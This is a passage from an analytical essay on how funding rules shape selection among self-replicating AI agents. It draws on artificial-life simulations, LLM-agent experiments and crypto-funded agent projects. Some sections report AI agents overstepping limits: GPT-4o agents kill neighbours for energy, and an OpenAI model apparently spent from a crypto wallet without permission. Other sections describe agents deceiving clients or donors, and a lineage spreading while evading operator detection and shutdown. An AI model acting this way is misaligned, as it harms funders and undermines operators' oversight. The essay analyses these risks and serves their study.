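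Some of the small programs were parasites. Tierra's programs use short patterns of instructions to mark where their parts begin and end. In one mutant, an error in a marker made the program measure its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it left its copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could still reproduce by running the copying routine of a nearby program. This did not directly harm the host, but the parasite had less code to copy and competed with the host for time and memory. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered.

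Some programs of 79 instructions became immune to these parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the immunity. Hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the address and length in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to a similar neighbour then replaced the hyper-parasites, and cheats of 27 instructions later invaded their groups.

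For AI agents, this suggests two gaps in a rule that charges parents only for computing. An agent could save money by relying on tools that other lineages build and maintain, as the parasites relied on their hosts' code. An endowment could also end up being used by another lineage if its owner cannot protect it, as happened with the parasites' processors.

Avida, a later system that builds on Tierra, gives each program a region of memory that other programs cannot reach. It also runs a program faster the better the program performs logical operations, according to *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021). The system still supplies the processor time, but it allocates that time according to performance instead of giving every program the same share.

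Schmidgall's own experiment rewarded only copying, and the programs did no other work. Each program trained a small neural network to write out the program's code, then started two altered copies and stopped. The computer had room for 16 programs, and once it was full, each new program displaced the oldest, so a slow program could lose its place before it reproduced. Copies inherited their parents' training settings with small random changes. Over 500 programs, the average time needed to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41, although nobody had selected the programs for speed.

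### Parents who provide for their children

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape (1996) is a grid on which simulated agents live by gathering sugar. The agents differ in vision (how far they can see sugar) and metabolism (how much they burn each turn), and children inherit a mixture of their parents' traits. Parents also give up some of their own sugar for each child. In *Sugarscape Leicester*, a teaching version of the model, each parent gives a newborn half as much sugar as that parent was born with. An agent can have children only if it holds at least as much sugar as it was born with.

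Epstein and Axtell then let agents leave their remaining sugar to their children when they died. This weakened selection for good vision. MIT Technology Review reports that average vision fell over time, and quotes Epstein's explanation that "inheriting sugar buffers you against natural selection." Accounts differ on whether vision fell or only improved less than it did without inheritance.

An agent that burns 3 units of sugar a turn and finds only 2 will starve after 20 turns if it starts with 20 units. If it inherits another 100, it can last 120 turns, and for much of that time it will have enough sugar to reproduce.

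Parents endowed their newborns whether or not there were bequests, so the experiment compared more parental support with less, not with none. It still suggests a drawback of large endowments, because the more a parent provides, the longer a copy that earns too little can survive and reproduce. A high minimum endowment for AI agents might therefore weaken selection for earning, although nobody has tested this.

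Sugarscape's rules also make readiness to reproduce partly heritable. An agent born with little sugar needs less before it can have children, and it gives those children little. But Epstein and Axtell's result concerns vision, so we can't infer from it whether small endowments spread.

### The same birth with and without a charge

The closest thing to a direct test came from an ambiguity in another model. Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* places agents on a grid of 900 squares, where they move at random and play a game with their neighbours. Two cooperators gain 5 units each, two defectors both lose, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains and the cooperator loses. Each agent always cooperates or always defects, and its children inherit its strategy. An agent dies if its balance falls below zero. If its balance exceeds a threshold, it can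 have a child in an empty square beside it, and the child starts with 6 units.

In *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Radax and Rengs (2009) could not tell from Epstein's description whether those 6 units came out of the parent's balance, so they programmed both versions. They also varied six other details, such as whether dead agents disappear at once or at the end of the turn. That gave them 64 pairs of settings that differed only in whether the parent paid. They ran each setting 30 times.

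When agents had no maximum age, the average number of defectors was lower in all 64 pairs if the parent paid. In one pair, there were 145 defectors when parents paid and 169 when births were free. Whether the parent paid made a statistically significant difference in 61 of the 64 pairs, but in only 38 when agents could live at most 100 turns.

Charging parents did not make the population smaller. Agents filled nearly every square whether parents paid or not, because they ran out of space before they ran out of money. Making AI agents pay for their own copies might likewise leave their number unchanged if something other than their budgets, such as the supply of processors, limits it.

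Radax and Rengs do not explain why defectors did worse. One possibility is that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns back the 6 units in two games, while a defector that has just spent 6 units on a birth has less left to cover its losses against other defectors.

This comparison has two weaknesses as a test of parent funding. In the free version, the child's 6 units are newly created instead of taken from other agents, so the two versions differ in both who pays and how much wealth is created. Every agent also has the same threshold for reproducing. The experiment shows that charging parents can change which strategies spread, but not whether the charge weakens selection for copying.

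Who paid had a less consistent effect than whether agents acted one at a time or all at once, which made a significant difference in every comparison, with or without a maximum age.

In *Cooperative Behavior in Pre-State Societies* (Vasellini, Ferrandino and colleagues, 2025), a parent always splits its resources equally with its child, which is budget division. The model resembles Sugarscape and represents Aksum, an ancient society in what is now northern Ethiopia. The only trait a child inherits is a tendency to contribute to communal projects that make nearby land more fertile. Clusters of contributors formed at first, but by the end agents that did not contribute dominated the map. Budget division did not stop agents from exploiting the projects, because everyone nearby benefited from the better land. Vasellini and colleagues did not run a version in which parents kept all their resources,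 so we cannot tell whether budget division slowed the decline in contributors.

### Language models with equal budgets

Hintze also bred a population of 100 "organisms", very small language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their offspring. Hintze deliberately began with a poor copier, which copied its text exactly in about 5.5% of its offspring. Most of the inexact copies did not work.

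In each generation, every organism received a new budget B of 40 TFLOP (trillion floating-point operations, a measure of computing). It spent an amount C on training its model and R = 1 TFLOP on each offspring. The number of offspring was therefore

k = (B − C)/R

rounded down to a whole number. The ancestor spent 15.6 TFLOP on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. Hintze put the offspring of all organisms together and drew 100 at random to form the next generation.

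Two mutations transformed the population.

| Organism | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation enlarged the model. Training then used more resources and organisms had fewer offspring, but six times as many of those offspring were exact copies. The second mutation sped up learning, which improved copying further and reduced the resources needed for training. After 16 generations, organisms made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time on average, and all 88 working organisms carried both mutations. The population had nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when each generation had only 7 to 12 working organisms.

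In an earlier experiment, Hintze selected parents for speed alone, so organisms that used less computing for training were more likely to become parents, whether or not their offspring would work. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model had won 99 of the 100 draws to become a parent. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

This extinction does not show what would happen to agents in a common pool, because Hintze's procedure made one defective organism the parent of almost the whole next generation. If agents started their own copies, a lineage whose copies did not work would stop growing. The experiment does show that the number of copies is a poor measure of success when many are defective, which is one reason to measure a lineage over several generations.

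Hintze's main experiment is a mixed case. Training and the 1 TFLOP per offspring come out of the parent's budget, but the experimenter gives each child 40 TFLOP, however many siblings it has. The total supply is fixed at 4,000 TFLOP per generation for 100 places, so a lineage's share of the computing always equals its share of the population, as in a common pool.

The lineage's survival in the experiment depended on copies receiving new budgets. If the ancestor had instead had to provide for its offspring out of its own 40 TFLOP, with no income, it would have had 23.4 TFLOP left to give a copy after training its model and making one copy. That copy could have done the same and passed on 6.8 TFLOP, which is too little to train another model, so the lineage would have ended.

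The organisms also had no inherited tendency to copy more or less often, and each made as many offspring as it could afford. They inherited the cost of training and the accuracy of copying, so selection could improve their efficiency but could not favour restraint in copying.

In one of Hintze's longer experiments with single lineages, selection took into account the compute used for copying, which fell from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026. In another, selection counted only how well the organism performed a simple task, and a mutation in an early step doubled the compute used for copying, from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP. These are single runs, but they fit the expectation that agents will use less compute for copying only if wasting it reduces their own success.

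### Programs that overwrite each other

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) began with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes and ran them in pairs as computer programs. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used 1 for every instruction it ran. A program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. A compact copying routine takes only 11 bytes, and programs that copied themselves arose from the random bytes.

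The copier spends energy on the instructions but gives none to its copy. The copy takes over its victim's place, apparently with any energy left there, and then receives 24 units per round like every other program. This design again combines a grant to each newborn with a charge for copying. The programs inherit their entire code, so they do inherit how quickly and how often they copy.

Jha and colleagues were mainly interested in theft. One instruction drains energy from the partner, but a fifth of the energy is lost in the transfer. Programs evolved to use the instruction rarely. Jha and colleagues argue that this is because heavy stealing leaves too little energy in the pair for either program to finish copying itself. Another reason may be that programs reproduce by overwriting their partners. If a program takes 10 units from its partner and then overwrites it, the program gains 8 units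 but its new copy has 10 fewer, so the lineage loses 2.

The order of events could reverse the outcome. In a simpler model, agents always cooperated or always defected, and those with more energy were more likely to reproduce. When reproduction depended on energy after the encounter, defectors took over, because what they had just gained helped them to copy. Cooperators took over when it depended on energy before the encounter. They also won if agents copied themselves before the encounter, since a defector then had to face its own copy.

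Another version of the experiment gave free energy only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a set level. The others could earn energy by solving addition problems. The higher Jha and colleagues set that level, the fewer problems the programs solved. In Sugarscape, resources that agents received from their parents also weakened selection for finding food.

### Agents that run on large language models

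In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had large language models control agents in a world like Sugarscape. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay where it is and 2 to move, and it dies when it runs out. Reproducing uses 150 units, as much as the agent gains from three energy sources. The prompt included the option to reproduce but no instruction to do so.

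With plentiful energy, a population of agents running GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially for 200 steps, even though each parent had to give up 150 units of energy to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami do not say how much energy a newborn receives, so the parent may have passed on all, some or none of the 150 units.

Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority saved more first. Selection could act on this difference if children inherited it. But all the agents ran the same model with the same basic prompt, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no way for children to inherit a tendency to save, so the variation they observed in when agents reproduced is not evidence that this timing evolved.

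In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy within reach. An attack kills the victim and gives its energy to the attacker. Agents running GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but the rate fell to 17% when the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game. Where such attacks are possible, requiring parents to use their own energy for copying does not guarantee that they bear the loss, because they can take energy from other agents.

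Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, charged two parents different amounts, following Trivers's theory of parental investment. Eight "providers" could propose to have a child, and eight "choosers" could accept or refuse. Providers paid 6 units of food and 3 tokens (the simulation's currency), while choosers paid 12 units of food and 5 tokens. The offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' abilities, with random changes, and the average of their parents' "vitality", which determined their starting resources.

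There were 17 attempts to reproduce and only 3 offspring. According to Pasichnyk's description, a chooser pays the full cost even if it refuses. Refusing saves it nothing, so the small number of offspring is not a sign that choosers were selective because they had more to lose. Pasichnyk ran this experiment only once, for 40 turns, and three births are too few to show selection of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every agent's decisions, so a tendency to reproduce could not be inherited separately from the abilities that the prompt described.

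### What was inherited and who provided for the newborn

| Simulation | What the parent pays | What the newborn receives | What is inherited | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Processor time for copying | A processor from the system | The whole program, including copying speed | Parasites and small programs when turns favoured small size |
| Avida | Processor time for copying | Processor time from the system, according to work | The whole program | Ability to perform logical operations |
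| Schmidgall | Time spent on training | A place taken from the oldest program | Training settings, and so copying speed | Copying four times as fast |
| Sugarscape | Half its own starting sugar | Sugar from both parents, and more at their death if inheritance is on | Vision, metabolism and size of endowment | Poorer vision with inheritance than without |
| Radax and Rengs | 6 units or nothing | 6 units | Cooperation or defection | Fewer defectors when the parent pays |
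| Vasellini and colleagues | Half its resources | Half its parent's resources | Tendency to contribute | Non-contributors dominate |
| Hintze | Training, and 1 TFLOP per offspring | 40 TFLOP from the experimenter | Training cost and accuracy of copying | More accurate copying |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 unit per instruction | The victim's place, and 24 units per round from the system | The whole program, including copying | Self-copying with little stealing |
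| Masumori and Ikegami | 150 units | Not stated | No differences in copying | No evolution |
| Pasichnyk | 6 food and 3 tokens, or 12 food and 5 tokens | Resources that depend on its vitality | Abilities and vitality | Too few births to tell |

In Tierra and in the experiments by Schmidgall and by Jha and colleagues, programs inherited differences in copying speed but received no resources from their parents. In the Aksum model and half of Radax and Rengs's runs, parents provided for their children, but the children inherited differences in cooperation instead of copying speed. Sugarscape comes closest to combining parental provision with inherited differences in reproduction. Its parents give their children resources, and the amount an agent needs before it can reproduce tends to be similar to what its parents needed. But these resources always come from parents, so Sugarscape offers no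 comparison with children funded from a common pool.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs agents that do the same work equally well and differ only in an inherited *copying threshold*, the balance at which an instance starts a copy. For example, half the instances could copy when they reach 20 units and the other half when they reach 80, with each copy inheriting its parent's threshold exactly. The experimenter would then run the same starting population under three funding rules:

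- With a common pool, the operator divides a fixed supply of computing equally among all running instances, and the parent pays nothing for its copy.
- With a divided budget, the parent gives the copy half of its balance.
- With a fixed endowment, the parent must give the copy 40 units and keep at least 40 itself.

The total supply of computing from outside should be the same under all three rules. This would avoid the problem in Radax and Rengs's comparison, where each free birth added 6 units to the world.

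Another difficulty is that a parent that copies for free stays above its threshold and could copy again immediately, so the threshold would delay only its first copy. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter could require each instance to accumulate the full threshold amount again before its next copy, without taking that amount away from it.

Both headcount share and resource share need measuring, because dividing a budget should by itself change only headcount share. How copies earn also matters, so the predictions below cover two cases. Each instance either earns a surplus of 1 unit a day whatever its balance, or earns in proportion to its balance, which then doubles in 40 days. Both cases start with 20 instances of each type, with 40 units per instance, and assume there is room to grow.

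| Funding rule | How instances earn | Low-threshold type's headcount share after 40 days | Its resource share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | Equal shares of the supply | Above 50% and rising | Rises with headcount |
| Divided budget | In proportion to balance | 80% | 50% |
| Divided budget | 1 unit a day each | 97% | 89% |
| Fixed endowment of 40 | Either way | 50% | 50% |

With a divided budget, the low-threshold instances immediately split into 80 instances that hold 10 units each. If pay is proportional to balance, both types then double every 40 days and their shares stay constant. If every instance earns a net 1 unit a day, the low-threshold type doubles every 10 days and ends up with more instances and more resources. The fixed endowment removes the difference, because no instance can copy before it holds 80 units.

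These figures follow from the assumptions, and the experiment could prove them wrong. If the low-threshold type gained resource share under a divided budget even with proportional pay, copying would have some benefit that the calculation omits. If it still gained on its rival under a fixed endowment, that would suggest copies were returning their endowments to their parents.

Each combination would need many runs, as in Radax and Rengs's 30 per setting, because chance can determine whether a small lineage survives. Some runs should contain two groups with the same threshold, to show how far their shares drift without selection. The experimenter should also vary the order of events and what happens when the machines are full, since both can change which agents spread. Once the results with two fixed thresholds are clear, copies could inherit a slightly altered threshold, to show how selection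 changes it under each rule.

Simple programs could run this experiment with little compute. A version with language model agents could use a world like Masumori and Ikegami's and put the threshold into written instructions that each parent passes on word for word. An agent may ignore the instruction, so the experimenter would have to record the balance at which each agent actually copied itself. If copies did not behave like their parents, selection would have had nothing inherited to act on, and a stable mix of types would be weak evidence about the effect of the funding rule.

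## When someone other than the parent pays

Programmers have already built systems in which parent agents pay for their copies. In most of them, the parent's money comes from someone else, such as a user, customer or investor. Which agents get to copy themselves then depends partly on what that outsider is paying for.

### Budgets inside a team of agents

Software that splits one job among several agents keeps the strictest accounts. It follows the *budget conservation* rule in Ye and Tan's framework, which says that the helpers' combined budgets may not exceed the budget of the agent they work for. No allocation broke this rule in Ye and Tan's 50 trials.

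*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the budget totals before any agent starts. In one example, the coordinating agent may use 30 rounds of work, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. Its three helpers together get all the rounds and calls, but only 160,000 tokens. The software would refuse a fourth helper that needed any rounds or calls, even though 340,000 tokens are left. The proof that total use stays within the budget assumes that every tool uses a known, fixed amount, which is not true of a call to a language model.

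Most people want such limits to avoid large bills. Ye and Tan mention an engineering team that received a $47,000 bill after two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. In their test on 70 programming problems, agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. The agents with limits solved 53% of the problems and those without solved 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

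Lost messages can still make the total wrong, as in the earlier case of a refund followed by a late payment. Zhu and Wang, who treated that problem in October 2026, also consider a helper that gets money from two agents. If both agents' budgets come from the same 100 units, the helper must not count them as 200. Zhu and Wang therefore give each unit only one owner at a time. They also prove that if two branches of a team lose contact, letting both spend the same unit risks overspending. A lineage spread over several cloud companies would have the same problem with a shared account.

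None of this produces selection between lineages, because the helpers are usually temporary and leave no copies. Users may still keep the coordinating agents whose teams do well, but that selects for usefulness. Budget conservation also doesn't stop the user from topping up the coordinating agent's budget.

### Servers that pay for their own successors

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a system in which copies do last and have descendants. Each "node" is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, fixed rules determine whether the node extends its lease or starts a child, with no language model involved. The parent pays for the child's first 30 days and gives it 40% of the Bitcoin left over.

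The nodes also inherit a copying threshold, which makes this system the closest so far to the missing experiment in the previous section. After a birth, a parent must still have enough money for 60 × (1 + caution) days of rent. Caution is a trait that ranges from 0.35 to 0.9, so the threshold is between 81 and 114 days. A child inherits its parent's caution with a small random change and a slight pull towards 0.5.

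Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the nodes' real code in a simulated server market. In one run, the founder started with €10,000 and no node had any income. The founder had 32 descendants within 25 days, and by day 153 every node had run out of money. Each node's rent was €3.27 a day, so €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of running, whether one node uses them all or 33 nodes use about 93 each. The median node lasted 90 days. As in the example with divided claims, copying spread the founder's money over more nodes without adding to it.

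In the other run, the experimenters paid the nodes an income, and the total rose with the number of nodes. Parents still paid for births, but each birth brought the lineage a new income. About half the payments got lost, but what arrived was still roughly five times the rent. An average child therefore received as much from the experimenters in six days as its parent had paid for the child's first lease.

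Over 510 days this fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse compared the more and less cautious nodes after day 200, once nodes varied more in caution. While income was coming in, the less cautious half had nearly 50% more children, at 0.0294 per node per day against 0.0198. Caution didn't help when the income stopped either, as the more cautious nodes died slightly faster, at 0.0088 a day against 0.0066.

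This fits the earlier prediction that a low copying threshold wins under a divided budget if every copy earns the same amount whatever its balance. But it is not as clear that the less cautious nodes were taking over. On day 450, the low third of the caution range held 40% of the live nodes and the high third held 43%. The middle third had shrunk from 43% on day 90 to 16%. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. The birth rates support that conclusion better than the make-up of the fleet does. This was one run with about 80 nodes at most, so chance could explain much of this.

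A dying node sends its remaining money to the richest node it can find, related or not. A lineage can therefore grow on money from unrelated nodes, which also makes lineages harder to compare. No run had anyone other than the parent pay for births, so we can't tell how much the charge slowed copying.

### Agents with sponsors

Conway Research's *Automaton* applies a similar rule to agents that run on language models. An agent pays for its own computing and stops when its balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent a new virtual machine, fund a child's wallet and write the child's first instructions. The documentation mentions no minimum for the child's funding, so this is budget division.

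An Automaton agent that runs low on money switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. A child that starts with little money may therefore be worse at earning, which gives parents a reason to give it more. This weakens the earlier objection that a copy is fully competent however little it starts with, at least for agents built this way.

According to the documentation, an agent can survive only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". But the software includes a command that lets the agent's human creator add money to its account. A creator who uses it often enough can keep an agent alive even if it earns nothing, and if that agent has children, the creator pays for them too.

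Conway Research gives no figures for earnings or descendants. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, said that thousands of agents were already running and had used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The dollar figure measures spending rather than earnings, and the number of running agents does not show how many have another agent as a parent.

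The few public accounts of agents trying to earn a living are discouraging. One agent, Sami, began in March 2026 with $600 and 27 days to become self-supporting. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reported no revenue after four days. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* (samiopenlife) reported that after 79 days Sami had spent $2,370 and earned $50, all from one client. One publishing site had banned it, another had suspended it, and every bid it made on a job market for agents had been rejected.

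The original $600 and the $50 cover only $650 of that spending, so someone else must have paid the other $1,720 or still be owed it. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes Sami as the one survivor of six agents that each received $600. Sami's survival is better evidence of a patient sponsor than of a viable business, at least for the first 79 days.

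Sponsors can also shut an agent down early. *The Graveyard*, from build or die, lists 66 agents that ran on deposits and have stopped, some because their users shut them down. One had spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file and reading it back. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so we can't use it to work out how often such agents fail.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider what an agent would need to operate without sponsors. They call an agent self-sovereign if it can fund itself, run without human supervision, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. Such an agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts.

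In March 2026, Qu and colleagues thought such agents could appear soon but that important pieces were missing. Benchmarks suggested that agents could earn more than they cost on some tasks, but they tested each task separately, and keeping a business going for months is harder. Platforms ban automated accounts, as Sami found, and people can trick an agent into giving its money away. Work that pays well one month may pay nothing the next, and an agent that changes its methods in response may make them worse.

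Qu and colleagues also describe three ways to manage the money held by an agent's copies. Each copy can have its own wallet, all of them can share one with the developer, or each can have its own and pay the developer part of its surplus as a tax. They expect developers to start with sharing or taxation, because both let the developer profit.

If all the descendants in a family drew equally on one wallet, that wallet would be a common pool, which would undo parent funding within the family. The rule would still apply between developers, since each family would have to cover its expenses from its own wallet.

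### Investors who decide which agents reproduce

On Spore.fun, which opened in December 2024, reproduction depended on financial speculation. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and promoted it on the social network X. If the token's valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If it didn't reach that level within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was programmed to shut itself down. Each child got its own wallet and token, and a slightly altered version of its parent's settings, such as how often to post.

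The $500,000 was a threshold for the token's valuation, and having a child didn't use any of it up. If a token has a billion units and the last one sold for $0.0005, its valuation is $500,000, even if buyers have spent only a small part of that. The parent's wallet paid to launch the child's token, but after that the child depended on whoever bought the token.

It is unclear where failed agents' money went. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that it went to a communal treasury, while *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that it went back to the parent. The difference affects the incentive to copy, because a parent that gets a failed child's money back risks less on each copy.

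Hu and Rong studied the agents' posts and transactions and interviewed two developers. They counted 13 births: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, and only the original agent was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

Speculators put large sums into the first two children, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as their tokens existed. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced survival more than any trait in the agents' design. Automated traders also bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, which left little money for the child, and the developers changed the launch procedure twice to stop them. An agent's fate therefore depended on market mood and the developers' fixes as well as on its inherited settings, and 13 births are too few to separate these influences.

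Chaffer and colleagues report that investors who held a parent's tokens also voted on proposals for its children's characteristics and purpose. Adam and Eve had identical code, but they came to differ on such involvement. After about two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed the public's suggestions. If investors can both choose the parents and design the offspring, their role is close to that of a breeder.

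An earlier project, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024), ties funding to inheritance more tightly. Its small programs sell pictures and copy themselves once they have earned enough. Each program draws its pictures from an inherited "genome", which changes slightly with each copy, so programs with popular pictures should have more offspring. The population reached 225 on a test network, where the currency has no real value, so the sales aren't evidence of what people would pay for. But the design fully meets the parent-funded rule, since each parent has the money before it copies, and the programs that spread are still those whose pictures buyers like.

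### What the outsider is paying for

The effect on selection depends largely on whether another copy brings in more outside money.

| How the outsider pays | What one more copy brings in | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum for the whole lineage | Nothing | Neither fast nor slow copying |
| A price for each finished job | More income, if the copy finds work | Earning |
| An allowance for each running instance | Another allowance | Copying |
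| Part of each copy's endowment | Another contribution | Copying |
| Purchases of tokens or shares | More, if investors like growth | Appeal to investors |

Sponsors affect a lineage's growth especially strongly when they pay part of each endowment. In the earlier example, an instance with 16 units of capital has a surplus of 20, so its lineage grows at a rate of 1.25 per period. If a sponsor pays three quarters of every endowment, a copy costs the lineage only 4 units and the growth rate rises to 5. A fixed sum from the sponsor would also help the lineage, but would not reward it for each extra copy.

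Customers who pay by the job come closest to rewarding useful work, if they can judge the work. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay told in parables, imagines agents that start a copy whenever they have more than $150 and give it $50. One descendant finds that some clients will pay 20% in advance, so it takes the money and never does the work. It copies itself dozens of times before the job platforms notice. This can happen without any parent breaking the funding rule. An agent may also spend money that isn't its own. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission to pay for testing an app.

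Employers can watch an agent for longer than a one-time client can. An employer who orders copies of the agents that do the best work acts roughly like a farmer breeding chickens. Farmers pay for nearly all of a chicken's reproduction, and chickens are now the most numerous birds on Earth, but farmers decide which ones breed. Outside funding is less worrying when the funder has that much control. It is more worrying if managers judge agents by the agents' own reports, because then a flattering report can get an agent copied as much as good work can.

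Donors are probably the easiest funders to mislead, because they often pay for something they never see. Suppose a variant of the 16-unit agent spends part of its time asking for donations. It earns 5 units less per period but receives 10 in donations, which raises its surplus from 20 to 25 and its growth rate from 1.25 to 1.56. After five periods, its lineage has nearly twice the capital of one that only works. The calculation is the same even if the donations do no good. Agents that seem needy, likeable or conscious could spread this way, whether or not they are. Nobody has measured this in a population of agents.

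### Cuckoos and their hosts

In *brood parasitism*, which is well studied in birds, a parent gets others to raise its young. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, and the warblers raise the chick. The warblers make nearly all the parental investment, in Trivers's sense, but get no descendants from it.

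Many hosts have evolved defences. In the 1980s the zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs in the nests of British birds. Reed warblers accepted most models that matched their own eggs and rejected many that didn't. Species that cuckoos cannot use, such as those that feed their young on seeds, rarely rejected strange eggs. This is good evidence that the hosts' defences evolved in response to cuckoos.

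Hosts' defences weaken when cuckoos are rare. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos laid eggs in roughly a fifth of reed warbler nests in the mid-1980s, but in only a few per cent by 1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a badly matched model egg fell from about three quarters to a quarter. Brooke, Davies and a colleague thought this decline in rejection was too fast for genetic change alone, so the birds were probably adjusting to the risk. Rejecting eggs can also harm hosts, because they sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake.

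Hosts that inspect eggs carefully often feed any chick that hatches. A young cuckoo's rapid begging sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, and the hosts bring it about as much food as they would bring four of their own chicks. Some hosts do reject a chick after it hatches. In an Australian study, superb fairy-wrens deserted about 40% of the nests that held a chick of one species of bronze-cuckoo.

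People who fund agents may behave the same way. A company might examine an agent closely before opening an account for it, then approve repeated requests for more money. It might also stop checking if it hasn't caught a cheat for a year. Strict checks would cause honest agents to lose some funding, much as hosts that reject eggs lose some of their own.

Donors have less reason to become careful than cuckoo hosts do. A warbler that raises a cuckoo usually loses its whole brood, so selection for defences is strong, whereas a donor loses a little money and may never regret it. But people can warn each other within hours, while birds may need many generations to evolve a defence.

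Cuckoos need enough hosts, as the parasites in Tierra did. If they ruined most of the warblers' nests year after year, there would soon be few nests left to use. A lineage of AI agents that lives on gifts can't grow larger than its donors' money can support either, though it could become very large before it reached that limit.

### One uncharged lineage in 10,000

A rule that covers nearly every lineage may still fail because of the few it misses. An operator might exempt one by mistake, or a sponsor might pay for all of its copies. Suppose there are 10,000 lineages with one instance each, and one of them escapes the charge. As a result its growth rate is higher than the others' by 0.5 a day. The ratio of uncharged to charged instances after t days is

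e^(0.5t) / 9,999

The two groups are equal when e^(0.5t) = 9,999, so t = ln(9,999)/0.5, or about 18 days.

| Day | Uncharged lineage's share of all instances |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 18.4 | 50% |
| 25 | 96% |

Wider coverage delays parity only slightly. If one lineage in 100,000 escaped the charge, parity would come less than five days later. Reducing the advantage delays it much more. At 0.05 a day, parity would take about 184 days. The more a parent-funded rule slows copying, the more a lineage gains by avoiding it. If copies need only tiny endowments, paying for them hardly slows a lineage, so it gains little by escaping the charge.

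One reply is that computing is a physical resource, so exponential growth stops when the machines run out. If the uncharged lineage depends on a sponsor who can pay for 50 instances, it reaches that number in about eight days and then remains at 0.5% of the population, provided the other lineages stay the same size. But if it runs on the same machines as everyone else and its bills keep being covered, by a sponsor or through an error, its limit is the capacity of the whole system. Once the machines are full, the total population would stop growing, but the uncharged lineage could still displace the others.

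Detection can also limit the growth. Qu and colleagues point out that a lineage persists only if it starts new instances faster than others shut them down. Suppose charged lineages grow at 0.2 a day and the uncharged one at 0.7. Operators would have to find and shut down about 39% of the uncharged lineage's instances every day to stop its share from rising, and about half to stop its numbers from rising as well. Between those rates, its share would fall while its numbers grew.

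Those targets are demanding, but they assume that operators find each instance separately. Good records of ancestry would make them far easier to meet, because one discovery could expose the whole lineage. If each uncharged instance had only a 1% chance of discovery per day, operators would have an even chance of catching the lineage within about a week, when it had about 36 instances. A lineage that copied itself without authorisation onto outside computers would escape both the records and the charge. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, described replication onto outside infrastructure as not yet achievable.
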